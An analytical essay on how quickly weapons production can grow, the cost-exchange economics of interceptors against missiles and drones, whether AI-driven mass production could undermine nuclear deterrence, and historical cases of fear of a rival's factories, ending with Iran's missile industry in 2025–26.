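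Practice alone raises output much more slowly than it rose during the war. A plant must build 8.6 times as many aircraft in total to halve the hours each one takes. With a fixed workforce, monthly output therefore doubles each time the plant's age increases 4.3-fold. A plant that reached 100 aircraft a month after one year would reach 200 after a little over four years and 400 after more than 18. The American aircraft industry grew faster because it also hired more workers, going from well under 200,000 at the start of 1940 to about two million in late 1943. In shipbuilding, some Liberty ships cracked in service, and the economist Peter Thompson later found that new equipment and lower quality accounted for much of what earlier writers had attributed to learning.

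Individual plants increased output more slowly than the national totals suggest. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in spring 1941, completed the first aircraft there in autumn 1942 and approached one bomber an hour only in 1944. National output could rise sooner because British and French orders had started to enlarge the industry before the United States entered the war, and because car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to military work.

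### Doubling times compared

The doubling times below are for monthly or annual output, not for the total stock of weapons. The planned figures assume that the companies meet their targets on time.

| Weapon | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 2023–25 | 3 years |
| PAC-3 MSE, planned | To the end of 2030 | 3 years |
| THAAD, planned | Seven years from 2026 | 3.4 years |
| Tomahawk | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 8 months |
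| Tomahawk, planned | Seven years from 2026 | 3 years |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | Early 2024 to early 2025 | 4 months |
| Ukrainian drones of all kinds | 2024–25 | 14 months |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | 2025 | 4 months |
| Russian long-range drones | 2024–25 | 5 to 7 months |
| US military aircraft | 1940–43 | 9 months |
| US merchant ships, by tonnage | 1941–43 | 6 months |

Several of these times are shorter than the roughly one year that Binder and Forethought estimate for a fully automated industry. Yet none of the industries was self-amplifying. Willow Run made bombers, not machine tools or workers, and the Ukrainian workshops depend on Chinese motor factories that developed by serving civilian customers. Money and labour came from outside the weapons plants, so output could grow very fast while weapons took only a small share of the wider economy's resources.

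American aircraft output doubled four times between 1940 and 1944. It could not have doubled many more times, because by then the war was taking about two-fifths of everything the country produced.

A small weapons programme has much more room to grow before it reaches that limit. The PAC-3 contract averages about $8.4 billion a year, or roughly 0.03 per cent of American output. Eight doublings would make the programme 256 times larger, but still only about 7 per cent of the economy. That growth would take 24 years at today's pace of one doubling every three years, but less than three years at the pace of Ukraine's interceptor drones.

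## Whether mass production favours attack, defence or nuclear deterrence

Making 256 times as many interceptors helps little if the enemy also makes 256 times as many missiles. When both sides can mass-produce weapons, the outcome depends on how many interceptors it takes to stop each missile and how much damage the missiles that get through can do. Most countries could survive a few conventional missiles, but a few nuclear ones could destroy their largest cities.

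### Keeping up with the attacker

A defence can hold for as long as a war lasts only if

interceptors made per month ≥ shots needed per target × attacking weapons made per month

Armies usually fire two or three interceptors at each incoming missile because any one might miss (Fortune, 2026). Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, whether or not the others miss. On average, 20 missiles in 100 would get through with one interceptor fired at each, 4 with two, and fewer than one with three.

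In Asia Times, Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, puts Iran's output before the 2026 war at 1,200 to 1,500 ballistic missiles a year. Firing two interceptors at every missile would take 2,400 to 3,000 interceptors a year, more than the 2,000 PAC-3s a year that Lockheed plans to make. The comparison is rough, because Bryen gives no source for the Iranian figure, defenders can ignore missiles heading for empty ground, and they can also use other types of interceptor.

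A stock of interceptors buys time. The number of months it lasts is

stock ÷ (interceptors needed per month − interceptors made per month)

By July 2026 the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. If an enemy fired 100 missiles a month, each needing two shots, and the factory supplied 50 interceptors a month, a stock of 1,000 would last less than seven months. A large opening attack could use it up in days. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, and two shots at each would take more than 1,000 interceptors.

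A defender can also meet the condition by reducing the number of missiles the enemy can make or launch. After a week of American and Israeli bombing, Iran was launching 90 per cent fewer missiles. But a state that plans to defend itself this way needs its own bombers and missiles, which rivals may take for preparations to strike first.

### What it costs to stop a weapon

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker:

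shots needed per target × price of an interceptor ÷ price of an attacking weapon

If the ratio is 4, the defender has to spend four times as much as the attacker to keep up, which restates the interception condition in terms of money.

*The Cost of Interception* (Pryhodko, 2026), a study of US budget documents, puts the price of a PAC-3 MSE interceptor at about $4 million. Iran's Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which also mentions interceptor drones at $15,000. Ukraine has much cheaper interceptor drones, which cost as little as $2,100 according to Siegel, writing for the military news site Warrior Maven. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimates that an Iranian ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million, as quoted by Middle East Eye.

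| Attacking weapon | Defence against it | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Two PAC-3s | 4 to 8 |
| Shahed drone | One PAC-3 | 80 to 200 |
| Shahed drone | One air-to-air missile at $1 million | 20 to 50 |
| Shahed drone | One interceptor drone at $15,000 | 0.3 to 0.75 |
| Shahed drone | One interceptor drone at $2,100 | 0.04 to 0.1 |

The first ratio could be badly wrong, because outsiders do not know what Iran pays for its missiles. Bryen's figure is $100,000 to $300,000 each, which would raise the ratio to between 27 and 80. *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025), published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close ties with Israel, gives totals that work out at about $2 million to $11 million a missile. At the top of that range, two PAC-3s would cost less than the missile they stopped.

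The cost ratios for the Shahed depend heavily on the choice of interceptor. CSIS found that American forces had rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, so the widely repeated comparison with the Patriot doesn't reflect their usual practice. They more often used guns on aircraft and helicopters, or air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million. Gulf states may have fired Patriots at cheap drones early in the war.

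Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* estimates that the United Arab Emirates spent five to ten times as much as Iran in the war's opening days, when Iran fired 165 ballistic missiles and 541 drones at the Emirates, which stopped more than 92 per cent of them. The estimate assumes two PAC-3 interceptors for each ballistic missile, or about 300 in all, which is half of what Lockheed delivered in 2025. It also assumes that the Emirates spent $500,000 to $1.5 million to stop each drone, which is too high if guns shot down many of them.

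Cheap weapons cost more per hit when most of them never reach their targets. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* found that Russia uses about ten Shahed-type drones, costing about $350,000 in total, for each target it hits. That is still only about a third of the cost per hit of Russia's most cost-effective missile.

The US Army officer Peter Mitchell, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks that missile defences should be judged by the losses they prevent, not by cost-exchange ratios. A $4 million PAC-3 interceptor is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. Air defences also force enemy bombers to stay away, a benefit that no count of interceptions includes. This is a good argument for firing an interceptor, but it does not help a defender that has none left, and over a long war the cost-exchange ratio affects how soon that happens.

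A rich country can tolerate a bad cost ratio against a poor one. JINSA's *Burn Rate* estimates that American and Israeli interceptors cost about $1.5 billion in the twelve-day war of June 2025, against $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion for Iran's missiles, and argues that a longer war would have hurt Iran more. Equally rich rivals lack this advantage, so a race between them depends more on the ratio.

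A large enough lead in growth would have the same effect as greater wealth. If both countries spend the same share of their output on the contest, a defender facing a ratio of 8 needs eight times the attacker's capacity, which is a head start of three doublings. At a ratio of 0.1, the defender could be three doublings behind and still keep up.

Prices will also change. Lockheed plans a simpler interceptor, the PAC-3 ACE, at less than half the price of the MSE, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lockheed to make cheaper Patriot interceptors as air defense demand soars*. TechRadar's *The US wants thousands of cheaper missiles* describes another interceptor priced under $750,000. If two of the latter could stop a ballistic missile, the ratio would fall to 1.5 or less. But the robots that made interceptors cheaper would make missiles cheaper too, and if both prices fell by the same proportion,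 the ratio would not change.

The ratio also applies only if the interceptors are in the right place. Suppose a country has 100 cities and its interceptor drones cannot fly from one to another in time. An enemy with 500 attack drones at $35,000 each can send them all to any one city, so every city needs 500 interceptors. At $2,100 each, the 50,000 interceptors cost $105 million, six times as much as the attack drones. A longer-range interceptor that could protect ten cities would be worth up to ten times the price.

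### When both sides add forces

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that adding equal forces to both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. This is because an attacker gains less from choosing where to strike once the defender has enough forces to cover every place well.

In their example of a ground invasion, a border has ten points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops as the defender has there, and it loses two for every defender. There is also a limit to how many troops can usefully fight at one point. If that limit is 1,000, the attacker does best by sending 1,000 to as many points as it can, and the number who get through is

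points attacked × (1,000 − 2 × defenders at each point)

| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

Both sides have equal forces in every row, yet the invasion succeeds in some and fails completely in the last. If both armies doubled every year, they would grow from the size in the first row to the size in the last in about two years and four months. The invader's best opportunity would come about halfway through that period.

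Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the idea with the German invasion of France in 1940. France had fortified its border with Germany but had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and the Germans went around it. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap, which would have helped it more than a doubled army would have helped Germany.

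The result depends on the limit of 1,000 troops at each point. Without it, the attacker could send its whole army to a single point, and 80 per cent would get through however large the two armies became. More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern when the defender starts with gaps but can eventually cover every route, and when fully covering a route stops nearly everything sent along it.

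Missile defence probably fails this test. A defender would need so many interceptors in the air that no missile could get between them, but the interceptors would start to get in each other's way long before they were that dense. At lower densities, the number of missiles that get through grows in proportion to the attack. With two interceptors for each missile and an 80 per cent chance of a hit, 4 missiles get through out of 100, 40 out of 1,000 and 400 out of 10,000. To let no more than four through, the defender would have to fire four interceptors at each of 1,000 missiles and five at each of 10,000. Increasing the attack from 100 missiles to 10,000 would therefore require 250 times as many interceptors.

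Drones may be different, because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that larger swarms could at first help attackers, by letting them concentrate on poorly defended targets, but might later let defensive swarms win. They are far from certain of this, and warn that an unforeseen kind of weapon could matter more than any change in numbers.

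### How nuclear deterrence could end

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that suffers a surprise attack can still retaliate. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy the victim's weapons before launch, shoot down any that survived, or shelter its own people from the ones that landed. Mass production could help with all three.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence to be able to find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers with better sensors. It would also be able to slip millions or billions of mouse-sized drones into the rival's territory to sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could produce "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile".

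Building a thousand interceptors for each opposing missile could become affordable if industry grows as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. The American SM-3 IIA, which shot down a mock intercontinental missile in a 2020 test, costs about $37 million, according to Pryhodko's figures. At that price, a thousand for each of 1,000 opposing missiles would cost $37 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If the economy doubled five times and the price stayed the same, they would cost less than 4 per cent of a year's output.

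It is less clear how much such numbers would help. If misses were independent and each shot had an 80 per cent chance of hitting, ten shots would leave a missile only one chance in ten million of getting through, and the other 990 would be unnecessary. But interceptors of the same design are likely to share weaknesses, so a new decoy that fools one may fool them all. Defenders could also fire extra interceptors at the decoys, but a decoy can be as simple as a balloon, which follows the same path as a warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down.

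Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* also considers civil defence. Self-copying machines could dig deep, scattered shelters with their own air supply for a whole population, and build transport to evacuate the cities in perhaps a few hours. Once the machines had multiplied, the work might take only days. A government that also had masses of interceptors and weapons for a disarming strike might then believe it could win a nuclear war. Gubrud recognised that building the shelters would alarm rivals, but a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to go ahead, and nuclear powers might then follow.

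Submarines are the hardest part of most large arsenals to destroy, because an attacker has to find them first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. Sensors would already be 50 years ahead of what planners would normally expect at the end of that submarine's service life.

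This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues mention very sensitive magnetic detectors made from superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. These detectors would be more practical if superconductors worked at higher temperatures. AI is helping researchers look for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. AI might also help designers build submarines that are harder to find.

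Mass production could make up for poor sensors by supplying huge numbers of them. Covering the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean would take at least 1.1 million sensors if each could detect a submarine ten kilometres away, and at least 115 million if the range were only one kilometre. A fast-growing industry might produce either number, but a rival would probably notice so many devices arriving in the waters where its submarines patrol. The rival could then destroy the sensors, deploy decoys or move more of its warheads onto land.

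### Why deterrence might survive

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because a disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. Even a few surviving warheads could do more damage than any government would accept. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people, and many of today's warheads are more than ten times as powerful.

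Aschenbrenner's own examples show how high this standard is. He compares a country with superintelligence to the coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991, which lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. Both were remarkable successes in conventional war, but if defenders stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads, ten would still arrive.

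Gubrud also gave reasons to doubt his case for a disarming strike. A single warhead that gets past the defences can do unacceptable damage. An attacker can also set its warheads to explode when an interceptor hits them, which would open a gap in the defence for other warheads.

Gubrud also pointed out that states can mass-produce warheads as well as interceptors. Even with ordinary technology, he thought, China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and the United States hundreds of thousands. With molecular manufacturing, the numbers might reach millions. States might also build bombs designed to spread as much radioactivity as possible, since tiny machines could be especially sensitive to radiation. He called the result a new "balance of terror", far more frightening than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

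### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about how complete a disarming strike would have to be. The table below assumes that the attacker destroys some share of the defender's warheads before launch and intercepts some share of the rest, and that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| Warheads at the start | Destroyed before launch | Intercepted in flight | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
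|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 10 | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 99% | 100 | Almost certain |

Combining a disarming strike with missile defence is much more effective than either alone, which is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's view. But a tenfold increase in the target's arsenal cancels a tenfold improvement in either the strike or the defence. Good shelters would reduce deaths per warhead, though they would not save the city above. An attacker that moved its people underground beforehand would also give its target hours of warning.

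The attacker's leaders would also have to believe these percentages before ordering a strike. To be 95 per cent confident that the defence lets through fewer than one warhead in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure, because a system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. A country with self-amplifying industry could run that many, but it would be testing against its own idea of the enemy's decoys, and it could never rehearse the simultaneous strike on every submarine, launcher and command post.

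Gubrud doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal, but Aschenbrenner thinks the contest would be so one-sided that the attacker would suffer no significant casualties. AI might give leaders better estimates of the risk, but it could also make them overconfident. The fear of a disarming strike is dangerous even if no such strike would work. A frightened government might order its forces to launch as soon as its sensors showed an attack, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

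The outcome also depends on whether the country that is behind has time to enlarge its arsenal. The United States and Japan agreed in April 2026 to raise production of the SM-3 IIA interceptor to 100 a year. Suppose a leader starts at that rate, doubles its output every year, and needs five interceptors for every warhead. Its rival starts with 1,000 warheads and adds 1,000 a year, which is slower than Gubrud thought a large nuclear power could manage. The leader has enough interceptors only after about nine years, when it has made 51,000 and the rival has 10,000 warheads. If the leader's output doubled every month, it would have enough before the end of the eleventh month, when the rival had fewer than 2,000.

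If the rival's warhead production doubled as fast as the leader's interceptor production, the leader would never have enough interceptors. Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore works only if the rival cannot copy the leader's industrial growth, or fails to notice it for much of those eleven months. Gubrud thought such a large lead unlikely, and expected a country that was falling behind to keep its nuclear weapons, hide them better and build more, which would prolong deterrence but not guarantee it for ever.

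Preventive war is also less likely when states have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues expect the weaker state to have a strong motive to attack first only if AI's military benefits arrive abruptly.

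## Three cases of fear of a rival's factories: 1909, 1957–61 and 2025–26

Governments have more than once built or used weapons because of what they thought a rival's factories could produce. Britain ordered extra battleships in 1909 because it feared what German shipyards could build, and the United States enlarged its missile force from 1957 because it feared what Soviet missile plants could build. In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States gave Iranian missile plants as one of their reasons for going to war. None of these industries was self-amplifying, but officials had to judge a future arsenal from the plants that might build it, as they would with a self-amplifying industry.

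### German battleships, 1909

In 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that navies began to count only ships of the new type. Britain's large fleet of older ships lost much of its value, so Germany could compete almost from scratch. German law fixed how many ships the navy would begin each year. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, said the programme up to 1911 was three battleships and one armoured cruiser a year, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. As long as Germany kept to that timetable, Britain could work out the size of the German fleet years ahead.

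In the winter of 1908–9 the Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships early. In November 1908 builders were already collecting materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. Many historians have thought that the Admiralty made up the scare to get more money, but *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (Seligmann, 2010) shows that the Admiralty did have such intelligence.

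The growth of German industry was public knowledge. A newspaper account of McKenna's speech that March, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, reports that the arms maker Krupp and other firms could now supply the parts for eight dreadnoughts, twice the yearly programme. It also reports McKenna as saying that Germany had gone from two ships of dreadnought strength in 1907 to fourteen. The word "ships" must be a mistake for "slips", the sloping berths on which yards build hulls, because Germany had no dreadnought in service until that October.

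McKenna told Parliament that the Admiralty had known about the expansion of Krupp and the yards since the winter of 1907–8. The expansion had seemed natural, since Germany needed bigger works for its official programme and there was no sign of a plan to build early (Hansard (1909)). The reports of secret orders made the same slips and gun shops look much more threatening.

They also removed a safety margin. British yards had usually finished a battleship about a year sooner than German ones, so the Admiralty could wait to see what Germany began before ordering its own ships. According to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, now quoted Admiral Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, as saying that Germany could build as fast as Britain. The Spectator (1909) noted that McKenna had admitted the government no longer knew how fast Germany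 was building.

The table compares politicians' forecasts from that spring with the number of German dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, in service on the forecast dates.

| Forecast | German ships expected | German ships in service |
|---|---|---|
| Balfour, for December 1910 | 13 | 5 |
| Balfour, for July 1911 | 17 | 6 |
| McKenna, for April 1912 | 13, possibly 17 | 9 |
| Tirpitz, for autumn 1912 | 13 | 13 |

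Tirpitz, whose speech to the German parliament also survives in Papers Past, was exactly right. The intelligence had some basis, because he had promised two of the next year's contracts to private yards in advance. He said this was to get a better price. Seligmann points out that people reasonably assumed that ships begun early would be finished early, but these ships were not.

The government had already planned four new ships for the year, with the option of four more. The opposition campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July ministers agreed to build all eight. The navy's budget rose from about £35 million to £40.6 million the following year, a total that McKenna called gigantic (Hansard (1910)). In April 1912, the date that had caused the alarm, Britain had about 15 dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. The extra ships were still useful as part of Britain's lead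 when war came in 1914.

### Soviet missiles, 1957–61

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik in October. American intelligence agencies then had to predict how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy. They could track test flights by radar, and U-2 spy planes had photographed a small part of the country, but nobody had found a missile base. The agencies therefore relied heavily on estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could make. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this by boasting in 1959 that a single plant had made 250 missiles in a year.

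| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | About 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| Early 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The true number was about four. The estimates fell so far in 1961 because of the Corona satellites. The first to return film, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Later satellites covered the likely sites and found almost no missiles, which ended the belief in a "missile gap".

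The early estimates were probably less wrong about what Soviet factories could make than about what the Soviet government would order. The first Soviet intercontinental missile needed an enormous launch pad and took many hours to prepare, so the government bought very few and waited for a better design. Meanwhile it built hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still sped up the Polaris missile submarines and asked Congress for money to double Minuteman production capacity. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen in silos. Fear of a gap was only one reason for this, since the programme had begun under Eisenhower and the air force had wanted even more missiles. The United States was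 in fact ahead by 1962, and Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba that year partly to correct the imbalance cheaply.

American forecasters then made the opposite mistake. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the forecasts the Pentagon had published during the 1960s and found that most had been too low. The Soviet Union had finally started to build intercontinental missiles in large numbers, and officials kept expecting it to stop sooner than it did.

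### How many missiles Iran could make

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, starting a twelve-day war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited Iran's missiles as well as its nuclear programme. He said that Iran would otherwise have 20,000 missiles able to reach Israel by 2031. Israeli intelligence estimated that Iran was making about 240 missiles a month, while an American official had told the news site Axios that the figure was 50.

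These rates would lead to very different arsenals. Israel thought Iran had about 2,500 missiles at the time. Another 240 a month for six years would bring the total to about 19,800, which is presumably where Netanyahu's number came from. At 50 a month, the total would be about 6,100.

Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, tried to explain the difference from satellite photographs. He was then a student working at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. Most of Iran's missiles that can reach Israel burn solid propellant, which has to harden inside the motor, as in a PAC-3. Motors this large spend several days hardening in heated underground pits. Parkin assumed that this was the slowest step, so that

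motors per month = number of pits × (31 ÷ days in the pit)

The pits are visible from above during construction, before the building is roofed. Parkin used old photographs of the three known plants, at Khojir, Parchin and Shahroud, to estimate that they had 44 to 56 pits. Published studies of the type of propellant Iran uses gave hardening times of six to ten days. Together these figures imply a maximum output of 136 to 289 motors a month. When he excluded the shortest hardening time and the pits that looked too small for missiles able to reach Israel, the range narrowed to 136 to 217.

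The top of that range is close to the Israeli figure, and Parkin thinks that liquid-fuelled missiles could account for the rest. (The press report that gave 240 a month also gave 2,400 a year, which is only 200 a month and fits his range without any help.)

Changing two assumptions could bring his estimate most of the way to the American figure. More than a third of the pits were in new buildings at Shahroud, where construction had begun only in 2024. An estimate of current production would leave them out, reducing the number of pits to between 28 and 31. The studies of hardening times had also tested small samples, and a motor as thick as a missile's might take 10 to 14 days to harden. With both changes, the estimate is 62 to 95 a month. Parkin suggests that the remaining difference arose because the Americans were estimating Iran's actual output, which might have been lower than the pits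 allowed if chemicals were short or the government had chosen a slower pace.

If he is right, the two governments could have agreed on nearly everything about the same plants, with Israel estimating what Iran could make once Shahroud was finished and the United States estimating what Iran was already making. Neither government has confirmed this, and the number of pits is not a firm upper limit on output. The standard pits at Shahroud may be up to 3.3 metres wide, while the missiles are less than 0.8 metres across. Some American plants harden several motors in one pit, and Iran's maximum would double if it hardened two in each.

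By Parkin's count, the number of pits had grown by roughly 60 to 80 per cent in little more than a year. Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow about that fast, but the pits were a single expansion of a small industry that could draw concrete and labour from the rest of the country.

### Six months of rebuilding

Israel's targets in June 2025 did not match its fears very well. It mainly struck buildings that held mixers, the machines that blend the propellant, and left most of the casting pits intact. Israel's forecasts apparently depended on the newest part of Shahroud, but it hit only one small support building there. Netanyahu nevertheless announced that "we destroyed Iran's missile-manufacturing industry", according to Ynet's *Fueled by China*.

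By September Iran was rebuilding the plants but still lacked the mixers, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS. About 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, a propellant ingredient, began arriving from China at the end of that month. The War Zone's *Iran Ramping Up Missile Production As Another Potential War With Israel Looms* quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group. Iranian officials had told him that the factories were working 24 hours a day and that they hoped to fire 2,000 missiles at once in the next war, instead of 500 over twelve days. In December an Israeli officer told a parliamentary committee that Iran had resumed large-scale production (Vilches Arguello 2025, *Iran Accelerates Ballistic Missile Production, Israel Warns*). The strikes on the missile industry had therefore gained Israel about half a year.

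Shortly before the 2026 war, Israeli officials estimated that Iran was producing about 100 missiles a month and expected it to have at least 5,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ynet's *Israel racing to curb Iran missile surge*. They also said that many of the new missiles used liquid fuel because Iran could not get some of the advanced components for solid-fuel ones. A count of casting pits would have missed the liquid-fuel missiles.

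The Israeli figures are hard to reconcile. Israel believed that Iran had roughly 1,000 missiles left after the June war, and about 2,500 able to reach Israel when the next war began eight months later. Iran would have had to build nearly 190 a month to make up the difference. Either it was building almost twice as fast as Israel estimated, or more missiles had survived the June war than Israel estimated.

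### A hundred missiles against six or seven interceptors

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the decision by comparing production rates. He said Iran could make 100 missiles a month, while the United States could make only "six or seven interceptors" (Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026)).

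The second number is much too low for all American interceptors. Lockheed alone delivered about 52 PAC-3s a month in 2025. Rubio's figure would fit either THAAD, at about eight a month, or the navy's SM-3, at about six, both of which can stop longer-range missiles. But *Marco Rubio on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he had short-range missiles in mind, which PAC-3s can also stop. If each missile takes two interceptors, six or seven interceptors can stop three of the 100 missiles Iran builds each month. Adding the PAC-3s raises that to about 29, which is still far from enough.

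Rubio would have had a better case if he had compared how quickly each side could replace what it had fired. *Shallow Ramparts*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account of missile defence in the June 2025 war, reports that American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3 interceptors in twelve days. The THAADs were about a quarter of all the United States had ever bought. At the 2026 rate of 37 orders a year, replacing them would take four years. Iran had fired about 500 missiles at Israel and, at 100 a month, could replace them in five months.

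Three days after Rubio spoke, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the United States had "no shortage" of munitions (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Says the US Has No Shortage of Munitions for Iran War*, 2026). Rubio had to explain why the war could not wait, whereas Hegseth had to reassure people that the country could keep fighting it.

### What the bombing did to the plants

The second campaign against the factories was far larger. Lamson (2026), a former CIA analyst, reports in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* that strikes from 2024 to 2026 targeted more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 that made cruise missiles and more than 20 that made drones. Lamson adds that the attackers looked for bottlenecks such as guidance and propulsion, and also bombed civilian plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium. This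 time they systematically hit the motor plants above ground, including Shahroud, according to *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours more pressure on Iran. FDD quotes the American commander in the region, who told Congress that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85 per cent of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry.

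In March Netanyahu said that Iran could no longer produce ballistic missiles, and Hegseth said much the same in April. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that a Western official told Bloomberg in November that Iran was making up to 50 a month, about half the pre-war rate. The United States had thought Iran was producing missiles at that same rate of up to 50 a month before the plants were first bombed in June 2025.

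| Date | Who gave the figure | Missiles a month | What it probably measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Israeli intelligence | 240 | Capacity with the new plant finished |
| Before June 2025 | US official | 50 | Output |
| 2025 | Parkin | 136 to 217 | Maximum capacity for solid-fuel missiles |
| Early 2026 | Israeli officials | About 100 | Output |
| March and April 2026 | Netanyahu and Hegseth | None | Damage to the plants |
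| November 2026 | Western official | Up to 50 | Output, perhaps from stored parts |

An industry could have 85 per cent of its plants "damaged or destroyed" and lose only half of its output if some of those buildings still work or Iran could soon repair them. Lamson offers another explanation. He thinks Iran is assembling missiles from parts it made before the war, and that it might have enough for hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones. Croucher agrees about the stored parts, but adds that Iran can still buy others abroad. If they are right, Iran may now have very little capacity to make motors and still produce 50 missiles a month until the parts run out.

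Others believe that the factories themselves are recovering. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that Iran was rebuilding much faster than Israel had expected. If Iran returned to making 100 to 300 missiles a month, it could restore its June 2025 arsenal by early or mid-2027. An article in Real Clear Defense (2026) the same month found no significant public evidence that Iran had rebuilt its plants or copied them underground. The November figure fits Lamson's explanation better, though it does not rule out some rebuilding. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* notes that much of the industry is in hardened tunnels, and nobody outside Iran has been able to say publicly how badly the bombing damaged them.

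Even the number of missiles that survived is in dispute. American intelligence assessments leaked in May suggested that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its missiles. FDD thinks Iran lost between a third and a half, and objects that the leaked figure mixed cruise missiles with ballistic ones. By November, US officials estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles.

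### How far missile production explains the war

American leaders said that the factories were a reason to fight. In announcing the war, President Trump promised to "raze their missile industry to the ground", in words replayed at CSIS's *Epic Fury* discussion. On 9 March Rubio listed the factories among the targets (The New Region's *War aim is destroying Iran’s missile-launching capacity* (2026)). In an interview three weeks later he gave four objectives. The first three concerned Iran's air force, its navy and its ability to launch missiles, and the last was to destroy the factories so that Iran could not make more missiles and drones. The list, in Small Wars Journal's *Rubio on Objectives in Iran* (2026), does not include the nuclear programme. In the same interview Rubio made the classic argument for preventive war, saying that without the war Iran would have had "thousands of more missiles"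 in two years, which was an unacceptable risk (JNS's *Rubio says Iran at its ‘weakest point’*).

But Rubio also gave other reasons. Three days before the war he put Iran's nuclear programme "first and foremost" (Daily Alert, *Iran Has Posed a Very Grave Threat to the U.S*, 2026), though he called Iran's refusal to discuss missiles a "big problem", according to JNS. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the United States justified the war by the collapse of the nuclear talks. On 2 March Rubio said that Israel had been about to attack in any case, and that Iran would have responded by striking American troops (All Israel News, *Secretary Rubio*).

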